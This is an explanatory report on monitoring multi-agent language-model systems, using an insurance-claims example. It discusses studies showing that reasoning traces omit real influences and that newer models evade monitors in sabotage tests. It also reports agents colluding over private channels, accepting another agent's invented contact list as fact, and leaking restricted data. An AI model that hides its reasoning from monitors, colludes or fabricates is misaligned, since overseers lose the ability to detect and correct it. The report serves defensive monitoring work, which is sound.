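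*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested that claim on hard problems such as medical diagnosis. The researchers compared a model's answers with and without one fact about the patient. To use invented numbers, suppose the model gives the right diagnosis in 50% of attempts when the record states the patient's sex and in 40% when it does not. Then at least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or 20%, depended on that fact. The researchers counted written reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without it. Among correct answers that met this condition, sex influenced at least 19% and a clinical attribute at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

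This refutes the simple version of Emmons and colleagues' argument, because reasoning can be necessary for the answer without being necessary for every influence on it. But a narrower version could still be true. Bürger and colleagues themselves expect monitoring to work when the misbehaviour takes many consecutive steps of thought. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a compatible result from a benchmark called MonitorBench, where monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the steps before it. Bürger and colleagues used harmless tasks and models from two families, Qwen-3 and Gemma-4, so applying this to misbehaving agents is still partly conjecture. If it does apply, a complicated scheme to get around the insurer's payment limit would probably appear in the reasoning. A slight tendency to pay less to customers from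 one district might influence thousands of decisions without appearing in the reasoning for any of them, so the insurer would have to look for it by comparing payments across many claims.

Newer models may weaken even the narrower version. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI measured this control by giving models instructions for their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. For reasoning of moderate length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. As recently as March, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* covered a study in which most models scored below 10%, which OpenAI called encouraging. Astra can also do more without writing anything down. According to the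 news site Transformer, AISI found that Astra could solve maths problems this way that would take a human expert about half an hour.

OpenAI's evidence that Astra evades monitors comes mostly from tests in which researchers told it to. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so when a task requires long reasoning, a monitor should still be able to read some of it. Monitors can also read the agent's actions. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that received only its reasoning, but it almost never evaded a specialised monitor that also received its actions. It was more successful at keeping OpenAI's regular monitoring system from raising its most urgent kind of alert.

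Giving a monitor more information does not always help, though. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by AISI in which a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, monitored GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it received only the actions, and 51% when it also received the full reasoning. OpenAI's published account gives neither the number of cases nor an explanation, but persuasive excuses in the reasoning may have misled the monitor. The result conflicts with OpenAI's own broader tests, in which monitors did substantially better with access to reasoning than with actions alone. In December AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

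On this evidence, reasoning that describes a plan to break a rule is a good reason to pause a run, but innocent-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that the run broke no rules. The insurer could run its reviewing model twice, once on the actions alone and once with the reasoning included, and raise an alert if either review flags a violation. It would then miss no more violations than the better of the two reviews, but raise more false alarms.

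## Failures when agents hand work to one another

If an insurer's intake agent and assessment agent each subtract the customer's excess from a claim, a monitor that reviews the two runs separately could approve both. The insurer therefore also has to check what one agent gives another and what the second agent does with it. Handoffs mainly fail when information is lost or changes meaning, when a later agent accepts an earlier agent's error, when private data reaches the wrong party, or when an agent uses its permissions on behalf of another that lacks them.

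### Missing or misread information

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) describes a phone agent that did not tell its supervising agent what format a username had to have. The supervising agent didn't ask, and the logins failed repeatedly. In such cases, the sender leaves out something the receiver needs, and the receiver fills the gap with an assumption. Omissions are easy to make in free text because it has no blank field to show that a fact is missing. Signs of this failure include the receiving agent repeating an action that fails or using a value that appears in nothing it received.

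Reid and colleagues recommend *structured handoffs*. The sending agent fills in a form with fixed fields, and ordinary software checks the form before the receiving agent gets it. For a claim with a $2,000 repair bill and a $500 excess, the intake agent might produce either of these:

| Field | Complete form | Incomplete form |
|---|---|---|
| Claim number | 48213 | 48213 |
| Date of damage | 3 March 2026 | 3 March 2026 |
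| Amount | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| Excess already subtracted? | No | (empty) |
| Source of the amount | Plumber's invoice, page 1 | (empty) |

The software forwards complete forms to the assessment agent and returns incomplete ones to the intake agent, so the assessment agent never has to infer whether $1,500 is the amount before or after the excess.

But the form can't catch a wrong value in a valid format. If the intake agent misreads the invoice and enters $200 instead of $2,000, the form still passes because $200 is a valid amount. Requiring a field may even encourage guessing, since a model usually enters something when it has to. The form should therefore accept "unknown", and those claims should go to a person. The form also contains only the fields its designers thought of. If they had never realised that two agents could disagree about the excess, they would not have included a question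 about it.

Reid and colleagues count forms among the most effective technical investments against these failures, but Cemri and colleagues argue that better communication protocols are often insufficient, because the agents they studied misunderstood one another even within a single system and in plain language. The two positions are compatible in practice. The insurer's form specifies what a message must contain, while a protocol can standardise a message's format without specifying its content. Neither enables an agent to work out what another agent needs to know, which Cemri and colleagues regard as the underlying problem.

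### Errors that later agents accept

An agent often treats what it receives from another agent as settled. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, examined a trace in which one agent could not yet run a software test because a library was missing. It reported this, but included the output it predicted the test would give. The planning agent mistook the prediction for a real result and declared the fix verified. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in a chain of agents estimating probabilities, where later agents committed to a confident figure without checking whether earlier ones had found substantial evidence. Monitors can look for statements that become more certain as they pass from agent to agent without new evidence.

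Small error rates add up along a chain. Suppose each of the insurer's three stages handles a claim correctly 98% of the time, and no stage repairs an earlier mistake. All three stages handle 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 94.1% of claims correctly, so about 59 of the day's 1,000 claims come out wrong. A final check that catches half of them leaves about 29. To do as well without the check, the insurer would have to halve every stage's error rate.

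This calculation assumes that the stages' errors are independent, so a mistake at one stage makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The total would be only 20 wrong claims if all three stages made mistakes on the same 20 difficult claims, and 60 if no two mistakes fell on the same claim. Assuming independence therefore gives close to the highest possible number of errors, but it may overestimate how many the final check catches. A checker built on the same model as the earlier agents could get the same claims wrong. If it caught only a tenth of the wrong claims, 53 would remain.

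The check should compare the payment with the original invoice and policy, since comparing it with the previous agent's output would only confirm that agent's mistakes. Cemri and colleagues found that many checking agents did little checking even when told to be thorough. In one system, ChatDev, agents approved a chess program because it compiled, without testing it against the rules of chess. When the researchers added a check against the task's overall goal, ChatDev's success rate rose by 15.6% with the same underlying model.

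Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the strongest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. The insurer therefore also has reason to check early, by comparing a sample of intake records with the customers' documents before assessment begins.

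### Private data and borrowed permissions

If one assessment agent handles two neighbours' claims for damage from the same burst pipe in a single session, it might mention one neighbour's medical condition in a letter to the other. Reid and colleagues explain that developers train most models to talk to one user at a time, so the models don't reliably keep track of who is allowed to know what. They cite Mireshghallah and colleagues, who found that models leaked private information at rates of roughly 40% when summarising meetings between several parties, even with explicit privacy instructions.

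Software can detect some leaks of one customer's data into another's claim by searching outgoing messages for names, claim numbers or documents that belong to a different customer. It is safer to start each claim with an empty context and give each agent only the data it may pass on, because an agent can't reveal what it never received. A structured form offers less protection, since even one free-text notes field can hold anything.

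A handoff can also let a request bypass an agent's permission limits. Suppose a claimant asks the intake agent to change the bank account for a payout. The intake agent isn't permitted to do this, so it forwards the request to the payment agent, which is permitted and makes the change. Computer security specialists call this the *confused deputy* problem, which predates language models. Each agent made only tool calls that it was permitted to make, so a rule that checks each agent separately would miss the problem. A monitor can detect it by checking whether whoever originally made the request had the permission that the acting agent used.

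To prevent this, the software should carry the original requester's permissions along with the request and check them at every sensitive action. Reid and colleagues add that an agent should pass on only the authority the delegated task requires. They also recommend repeating the check after delays and handoffs, which would have caught the purchasing agent's outdated spending limit.

### How common the failures are

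Cemri and colleagues made the best-known attempt to count failures in multi-agent systems. Six experts started without a list of failures to look for and developed 14 types from 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. In each of three rounds, three annotators then labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. OpenAI's o1 model then used the definitions to label 1,642 traces from seven systems, which worked on programming, mathematics and general tasks.

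The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two labellers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. The annotators reached 0.88 on the traces they used to refine the definitions, and 0.79 on two systems they had not used for that purpose. 94% of o1's labels matched those of the human experts, but its kappa with them was 0.77, because most types of failure are absent from most traces and labellers would often agree on "absent" by chance. o1 missed 23% of the failures the experts marked.

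The researchers grouped the failures into three categories. Adding up their figures for the separate types gives these shares of all the failures found:

| Category | Share | Most common failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps; not recognising that the task is finished; disobeying the task's requirements |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning; drifting off the task; not asking for clarification |
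| Checking the result | 24% | Checking incorrectly; checking too little or not at all; stopping too early |

Reid and colleagues cite this study for the claim that roughly one in three failures comes from miscoordination between agents. That figure probably overstates the share due to handoffs. The largest item in the category is an agent acting against its own stated reasoning, which accounts for 13% of all failures and can also happen when an agent works alone. Failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information together make up only about 10%. This may be an undercount, because a misunderstanding at a handoff can also show up later as a failed check or a disobeyed requirement.

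The systems in the original study used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so each failure type's share may have changed. The shares also depend on how the agents communicate. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the same 14 types to newer agents that could consult a stronger model. On programming tasks where an outside rule decided when the agents consulted the stronger model, ignored input became a substantial source of failure, up from 2% of failures in the original study. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) considers agents with different principals and private information, and adds failures that the 14 types don't cover. For example, an agent may never discover that another agent has the ability it needs.

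Later work has also shifted attention from making errors to correcting them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones. In each debate, several agents discussed a question over more than one round. At least one error occurred in 91.2% of the successful debates, and reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. Agents failed to correct an error in 37% of the successful debates and 94% of the failed ones. Some of that gap is true by definition, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has left something uncorrected. The equal rate of reasoning errors is more informative, because it suggests that the insurer could not use a count of the agents' mistakes to predict which claims will come out wrong.

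Giving the agents a search tool cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, but increasing the group from three agents to seven made no significant difference. If the same holds for insurance claims, the insurer would gain more from letting its assessment agent open the original invoice than from adding assessment agents.

Failures are hard to count. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that multi-agent runs with wrong results often finish without an error message, and that different models reviewing the same run disagree about what caused the failure.

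### Tests in simulated companies

Ma and colleagues built five small simulated workplaces, each with roles, policies, permissions and a full record of events. They tested ten models in each workplace, usually three times per condition. Their 1,158 runs include 48 for a follow-up experiment and 90 in which a model reviewed a contract alone. A run counted as a failure only if it broke one of the organisation's rules and the exchange between agents had contributed to the violation. They used software to check this where possible, for example by adding up payments, and a language model to judge questions of meaning.

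| Situation | Failure | Runs with the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Several service agents compensate one customer | Together they exceed a shared cap | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| One agent asks a specialist agent for information on someone's behalf | Restricted information reaches that person | 70 of 90 (78%) |
| Agents choose a reviewer for a contract | They bypass the reviewer who can see the relevant policy | 149 of 240 (62%) |
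| A powerful vice-president blames a supplier for an incident | The reviewing agent names the wrong cause | 45 of 120 (38%) |
| Agents pass on news of a possible discount | The customer's email misstates whether anyone approved the discount or submitted it for approval | 38 of 150 (25%) |

In the compensation test, each agent could stay within its own limit while their combined payments exceeded the cap. A shared ledger that all the agents must check before paying would address this. The insurer's $5,000 approval rule would also need a shared ledger if several agents could pay towards one claim.

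The test of restricted information shows that giving an agent the means to check permissions is not enough. The specialist agent could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but never did in 90 runs. It disclosed restricted information 73 times, and the agent in the middle passed on 70 of those disclosures. In the personnel version of the test, salaries never reached the requester, but performance ratings did in 21 of 30 runs. The models may have recognised salaries as sensitive without checking anyone's permissions.

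The discount test shows a drawback of forms. In one example, a finance manager said in a meeting that he personally favoured an 18% discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. A summary left out that qualification, the customer database recorded the request as reviewed, and the final email presented the discount as approved. Across all the runs, 2% of the first summaries misstated the status of the decision, compared with 29% of the database entries that followed. This error most often began in the database's status field. A form that offers only a few fixed answers can turn a vague statement into a false one, so its designers need to include answers such as "discussed but not decided". Wrong information appeared at a handoff in 96 cases, and later steps in the workflow stopped 60 of them before they reached the customer.

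No model was the safest in all five situations, so choosing a different model would not solve the problem. Changing the workflow seemed to help more. Ma and colleagues repaired each workplace, for instance by carrying the requester's permissions through to the specialist, and ran it 20 more times with one model. The original failure recurred in only 3 of the 100 runs, all in the discount test. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a repaired workflow that still failed 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing 20 runs in a row. Fresh audits also produced 30 findings beyond the failures the repairs targeted. The rates in the table are not estimates for real companies, because the researchers designed the workplaces to expose these failures.

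### Monitoring the relations between agents

The idea of monitoring relations between agents, as well as the agents themselves, predates language models. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) describes a team of simulated helicopter pilots. In one run, three pilots were to fly to a given point, where two would land while the third scouted ahead. A sensor failed, so one of the two that should have landed never detected the point and flew on with the scout. None of the pilots noticed anything wrong, because each assumed that the others were still following the same plan. People watching the simulation quickly saw the problem, even without knowing its cause. Preliminary results suggested that such breakdowns in relations between agents contributed to more than 30% of the reported failures.

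Kaminka and Tambe's monitor for a team of pilots stored the relations that should hold between them, such as "all three pilots are following the same team plan". It inferred each pilot's current plan from its behaviour and raised an alert when the plans did not match. They proved that a single central monitor could guarantee either detecting every disagreement or avoiding false alarms, but not both. If the teammates monitored certain key members themselves, a simpler method could achieve both. That guarantee does not carry over directly to language-model agents, because the pilots chose from a fixed library of plans.

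The insurer can still use the basic idea by writing down relations that should hold between its agents' records. For example, software could check that the intake and assessment agents agree on whether the excess has already been subtracted, which would expose the double subtraction. But the check would miss an error if both agents agreed on the same wrong answer.

Somebody has to think of each relation before software can check it. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) instead learns what normal runs look like across all the agents at once. It logs when the whole application and each agent start and finish, every call to a language model and every use of a tool. It also records the text the models produce and measurements such as duration and the amount of text processed.

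LumiMAS then uses an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. The researchers trained this network only on normal runs, more than 2,000 for each application, so it reconstructs normal runs well and unfamiliar ones badly. LumiMAS flags a run if the average squared difference between the original measurements and the reconstruction exceeds a threshold. One version uses the performance measurements, another uses the text, and a third combines them.

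Across five types of failure, the combined version classified 75.0% of runs correctly. It caught 76.8% of the faulty runs and wrongly flagged 26.7% of the normal ones. Its accuracy was 94% when malicious web pages sent agents into loops, but only 48% when someone had planted false information in the agents' database, which is no better than chance because half of the test runs were faulty. The text-only version reached 72% on the same failure. LumiMAS took an average of 0.057 seconds per decision, compared with 8.4 seconds for the fastest reviewers based on language models, and training took just over an hour of CPU time.

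If these error rates held for the insurer, LumiMAS would flag 45 of the 59 wrong claims each day and about 251 of the 941 correct ones, so only 15% of its alerts would be true. In the researchers' tests, a language model that examined the flagged runs reduced false alarms by about 60%, which would leave the insurer with about 100 a day. The insurer could also raise the threshold, but it would miss more wrong claims.

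Even these figures are probably optimistic for the insurer. Solomon and colleagues tested mostly attacks and fabricated answers, and they acknowledge that LumiMAS is not designed to detect when agents check results inadequately. An intake agent that enters $200 instead of $2,000 takes about as long and writes much the same text as one that enters the right amount. LumiMAS would also need retraining after some changes, such as replacing a tool, but a rule that compares the form with the invoice would keep working.

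## Errors that a group shares: false consensus and drift

A rule that compares two agents' records can't catch an error that both agents make. The insurer can instead have several agents assess the same claim and follow the majority, which works well if the agents make different mistakes. If they make the same ones, the insurer gets a *false consensus*, agreement on a wrong answer that makes the answer look more reliable than it is.

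A group can reach a false consensus in two ways. Agents built on similar models may make the same mistake without any contact, which Reid and colleagues (2025) called *monoculture collapse*. Or an agent may have the right answer and abandon it because the others disagree, which they called *conformity bias*. Keeping the agents apart until they have answered prevents conformity bias, but not the mistakes they share because their models are similar.

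### What a majority vote is worth

Suppose five copies of the assessment agent each decide whether to pay a claim, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three copies are wrong about the same claim. The chance of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9%. (There are 10 ways to choose which three copies are wrong, and 5 ways to choose which four.) Over 1,000 claims a day, voting would cut the number of wrong decisions from 100 to about 9. But if the five copies always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the insurer has paid for five assessments to get the accuracy of one.

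Real groups usually fall somewhere in between. A common way to summarise them is the effective number of independent voters:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of agents and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Five agents with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5 voters. Adding more agents hardly helps, because at that correlation the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7.

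The formula is only an approximation. It gives the number of independent agents whose average error rate would vary as much as this group's, but that number doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. For example, if the five agents are either all right or all wrong together on a random 60% of claims and err independently on the rest, r is 0.6 and the majority is wrong 6.3% of the time. If the claims instead vary gradually in difficulty, r can still be 0.6 while the majority is wrong about 9% of the time.

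### Models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied how often different models make the same mistake. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so for the multiple-choice questions the researchers measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

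When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

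Some wrong answers tempt almost anyone, so similarity between models may not explain the whole excess over random choice. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they err together and is not a value of r.

Later studies measured r directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But the nine models counted as only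 2.0 independent voters on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

The newest models seem to share more of their errors than earlier ones did. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. Each model picked the better of two responses 91–93% of the time, but together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent voters.

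### Agents that abandon right answers

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested conformity in 23 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Each model answered a question alone, then answered it again after the researchers told it what other models had supposedly said. The table shows how often a model switched from a correct answer to its peers' wrong one.

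| What the peers said | Broad knowledge | Hard science | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Most gave the same wrong answer, one gave the right one | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All four gave the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

Some of the original answers were probably lucky guesses, which peers could overturn more easily. To reduce the effect of these guesses, Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at answers that a model had kept when one peer contradicted it. Four peers still overturned 14.7% of those answers on the broad-knowledge questions.

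Models conformed most when they could not check the answer themselves. The insurer should therefore expect less conformity when agents subtract an excess than when they give a fact such as the local price of drying out a room.

Telling agents to stand firm can also make them reject valid corrections. With the strongest previously published method that Hussain and Nielbo tested, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers on the broad-knowledge questions, but the share of corrections they accepted when their peers were right fell by 15.3 points. Asking the model to work through the question before answering improved both figures, but only in subjects where it could reliably derive the answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that promising agents a reward for correct answers did not significantly reduce changes from right answers to wrong ones.

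Hussain and Nielbo scripted the peers' answers. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) instead let three copies of a model discuss 2,400 questions. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers. Discussion raised accuracy by about one percentage point over an initial majority vote in two of the three models tested, and the gain in the third was smaller and inconclusive. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after discussion than in the control condition. In twelve-round discussions, the three copies were nearly equivalent to a single voter.

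Batra and colleagues also interrupted agents that were about to change their answers, after the agents had read their peers' messages but before they had written any reasoning. In one model, 65% of the agents already gave the answer they would later switch to, compared with 22% in the control condition. The gap was smaller in the other two models. The written reasoning may therefore justify a change that the peers' messages had caused, so a monitor that searches the reasoning for signs of deference could easily find none.

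### How a false item becomes accepted fact

Errors can also spread between agents that never discuss anything. In *drift*, false information enters a shared environment, other agents rely on it and repeat it, and the group comes to treat it as fact.

The AI Village agents' search for 93 contacts that o3 had invented is a good example. According to *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, which runs the Village, the agents wanted to gather 100 people to celebrate a story they had written. As they searched, they began to produce the missing evidence themselves. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's helpdesk. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had created the original empty file, did much the same and added three venues, and o3 eventually added some local media outlets. After that, an agent that looked for the list could find one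 with real addresses in it.

AI Digest adds that o3 often made things up, while the other agents tended to accept what they were told and save it to memory. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* quotes an operator's message telling the agents that some supposedly lost sign-up responses had never existed. He thought that one agent had hallucinated them "and then you all recorded it to your memory". His message is better evidence than the text around it, which is an AI-written summary that warns of possible inaccuracies. AI Digest doesn't know why the false list stayed in the agents' memories while they forgot other things, such as the artwork Gemini made for the event.

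The insurer's price guide sets a $400 limit for drying a room, based on a single quote. That limit could become accepted in the same way. Suppose other agents apply it to 50 claims, and a later agent checks whether $400 is reasonable by looking at past assessments. It finds 50 that agree, but all of them rely on the same quote. Records of where each figure came from would reveal this. Telling the agents that the limit is wrong may not be enough, because they could read it again in the guide, the old assessments or their own memories.

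### What a monitor can measure

A monitor can use four measurements to look for false consensus and drift. Some of them need *seeded* claims, which are claims with known correct answers that the insurer mixes into the agents' ordinary work.

| Measurement | What the insurer needs | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement before and after discussion | Each agent's answer, stored before it sees the others' | Agreement rises sharply but accuracy doesn't |
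| Answers changed towards the majority | First and final answers, plus seeded claims | Many changes are from right to wrong |
| Statements with no outside source | A record of what each statement is based on | The trail ends with something an agent wrote |
| Correlation of errors | Several agents' separate answers to seeded claims | Agents are wrong together far more often than chance predicts |

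Agents may agree more after a discussion because they corrected one another or because they misled one another. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, therefore measure separately how often initially right answers become wrong and how often initially wrong answers become right. They tested four small models with six simulated peers. When all the peers gave the same wrong answer, 62.9% of initially right answers became wrong, compared with 15.6% when the peers were divided. When all the peers gave the right answer, 51.5% of initially wrong answers became right, compared with 32.7% when they were divided. The harmful effect was larger, but this comparison probably exaggerates the difference because the divided group already favoured the right answer, with three peers giving it and the other three each giving a different wrong one. The insurer can still use the same two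 rates to decide whether discussion helps its own agents.

To measure correlation, suppose two agents answer 200 seeded claims separately and each gets 20 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 2 of the claims. If both are wrong on 13, then

r = (13/200 − 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.6

This estimate would be rough because it rests on only a few errors. With 400 test items, Hossain and colleagues' estimate of 0.56 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.68.

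A low correlation between votes can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues altered a test set so that judges with a shared bias towards one answer position failed together. The correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the judges looked more independent, but their majority decisions became less reliable. The insurer should therefore also measure how often the majority is wrong on seeded claims.

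Tracing statements to outside sources doesn't require known answers, so the insurer can do it for all its work. In the Village, tracing would have led no further than o3's message. But the $400 limit would pass this test because it came from a real quote. When an item affects many claims, the monitor should also count the separate sources that support it.

Software can sometimes detect from the discussion that the majority is wrong, for example when a minority points out an arithmetic error. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes a system that overturned 39 wrong majorities and 9 correct ones. It recovered only 22% of the cases where a minority was right, so it can't replace the other checks.

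### Reviewing models with the same blind spots

If the insurer uses a second model to review its assessment agent, the two may make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of claims. If their errors were independent, the reviewer would miss 10 of every 100 wrong decisions. With a correlation of 0.6, it would miss 64. (Both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 6.4% of all claims, which is 64% of those the agent gets wrong.) The reviewer is still right on 90% of all claims, so its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

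Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. This overestimate was especially large for models from the same company as the grading model. The grading model also underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, since it marked their right answers wrong wherever its own were wrong.

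A panel of reviewers has the same weakness, and letting them debate adds conformity. *SLMJury* (2026) found that in one set of debates between three reviewing agents, when the agents disagreed at first, wrong peers swayed the correct agent in 35–40% of cases. The insurer can reduce this risk by having each reviewer record its decision before it sees anyone else's, including the assessment agent's. The reviewers would still share any blind spots that come from their training.

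### Does mixing models help?

The evidence is mixed on whether using models from different companies reduces shared errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. The average correlation between leading models and smaller open-weight ones was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of voters from 1.9 to 3.8.

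But the small models were wrong more often. On one test, the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a group of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On another test, of safety judgements, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. The insurer would have to test both groups on seeded claims to find out which result applies to its own.

Voting can also do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested a subject closer to insurance, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority didn't always choose it. An organisation doesn't know in advance which model will be best, though seeded claims would help it choose.

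When models discuss their answers, the labels on their peers also affect whether they adopt a wrong answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) had 12 open-weight models face seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label, and 6.9% when the label said they belonged to a different model family. This result favours mixing model families. However, when the wrong majority came from the model's own group, a correct dissenter from another group made the model more likely to adopt the wrong answer. Models then did so 21.4% of the time, averaged over three kinds of group label. Asking the models to reason first removed most of these effects. The insurer could also leave suppliers' names out of the agents' messages.

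The AI Village group drifted even though it included models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so mixing models isn't enough to prevent drift. The case can't show whether mixing reduced drift, because nobody ran the same experiment with four copies of one model. Different models are less likely to invent the same list independently, but o3 invented this one alone and the others accepted it. Requiring every agent to find an outside source for a contact list before using it could have ended the search on the first day, whichever models were in the group.

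## Coordination that nobody authorised

The AI Village agents spread a false belief without meaning to. Agents can also engage in *collusion*, which is coordination among some agents towards an aim that their principals did not set or have forbidden. Suppose the repair firms' agents on the insurer's platform all raise their quotes by 10% in the same week. They may be passing on a rise in the price of timber. They may run on the same model and react in the same way to the same news, which is convergence without communication. Or they may be colluding to keep prices high, which the platform's rules forbid.

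Collusion differs from useful cooperation in its aim and in whether anyone permitted the contact, not in the amount of contact. The insurer's assessment agents might exchange dozens of messages to avoid working on the same claim twice, which the insurer would welcome. Convergence is easier to identify, because it should persist when the agents can't observe one another. If the repair firms' agents raise their quotes just as much when each runs alone, coordination isn't needed to explain the rise.

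### Measuring collusion by gain and loss

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, give a way to measure collusion in groups that are supposed to share one objective. Each agent controls some of the choices, such as which tickets in a software project it will take, and a formula scores all the choices together. A *coalition* is a group of two or more agents that coordinate their choices. The coalition is Δ-collusive if

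F(normal choices) − F(coalition's choices, with everyone else's at a baseline) ≥ Δ

where F is the common objective and Δ is a positive threshold that the auditor picks. Strictly, the first term should be the best possible score. Nobody usually knows that score, so in practice it is the score that the same system reaches without collusion.

Suppose four of the insurer's assessment agents share a queue. The insurer awards 5 points for settling an urgent claim and 1 point for a simple one. Two of the agents normally settle 8 urgent and 10 simple claims an hour, which earns 50 points, and the other two also earn 50. The first two then agree to close as many claims as they can, whatever the claims are worth. They now settle 2 urgent and 30 simple claims.

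| | Normal | With the coalition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for the whole group | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Claims closed by the coalition | 18 | 32 | +14 |

The common objective falls by 10 points, so the pair is Δ-collusive for any threshold up to 10. The coalition's gain of 14 claims makes collusion a plausible explanation for the drop. The drop alone would be weak evidence of collusion, since a slow policy database could have the same effect.

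Nakamura and colleagues also describe agents that care partly about each aim. Such an agent acts as if it were maximising

(1 − λ) × common objective + λ × coalition's objective

where λ runs from 0 (fully cooperative) to 1 (interested only in the coalition). In the example, the agreement pays off when 14λ exceeds 10(1 − λ), or when λ is above about 0.42. The models don't calculate λ. It is the auditor's summary of how strongly the coalition's aim seems to influence them.

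Colosseum tested nineteen models by giving two agents a channel that the rest of the group couldn't read. It used the agents' actions to measure the coalition's advantage and had a reviewing model score their conversations. Most models showed some tendency to collude even though nobody had told them to. The paper also reports "collusion on paper", where agents planned in their messages to collude but then often chose actions that weren't collusive. In those cases, monitoring only the messages would raise false alarms, and monitoring only the actions would miss an attempt that might succeed next time.

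The finding about private channels needs some caution. In one published example, an agent that wasn't told to collude claims a task that suits it and suggests that the pair avoid duplicating work, which reads like ordinary cooperation. Two agents with an extra channel may coordinate better with each other than with the rest of the group, and unintentionally leave the others worse off. The insurer would still want to know about the loss, but the remedy might be to give every agent the same information. The researchers also supplied the private channel, so their tests can't show how often agents would create one themselves.

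### Prices that rise without messages

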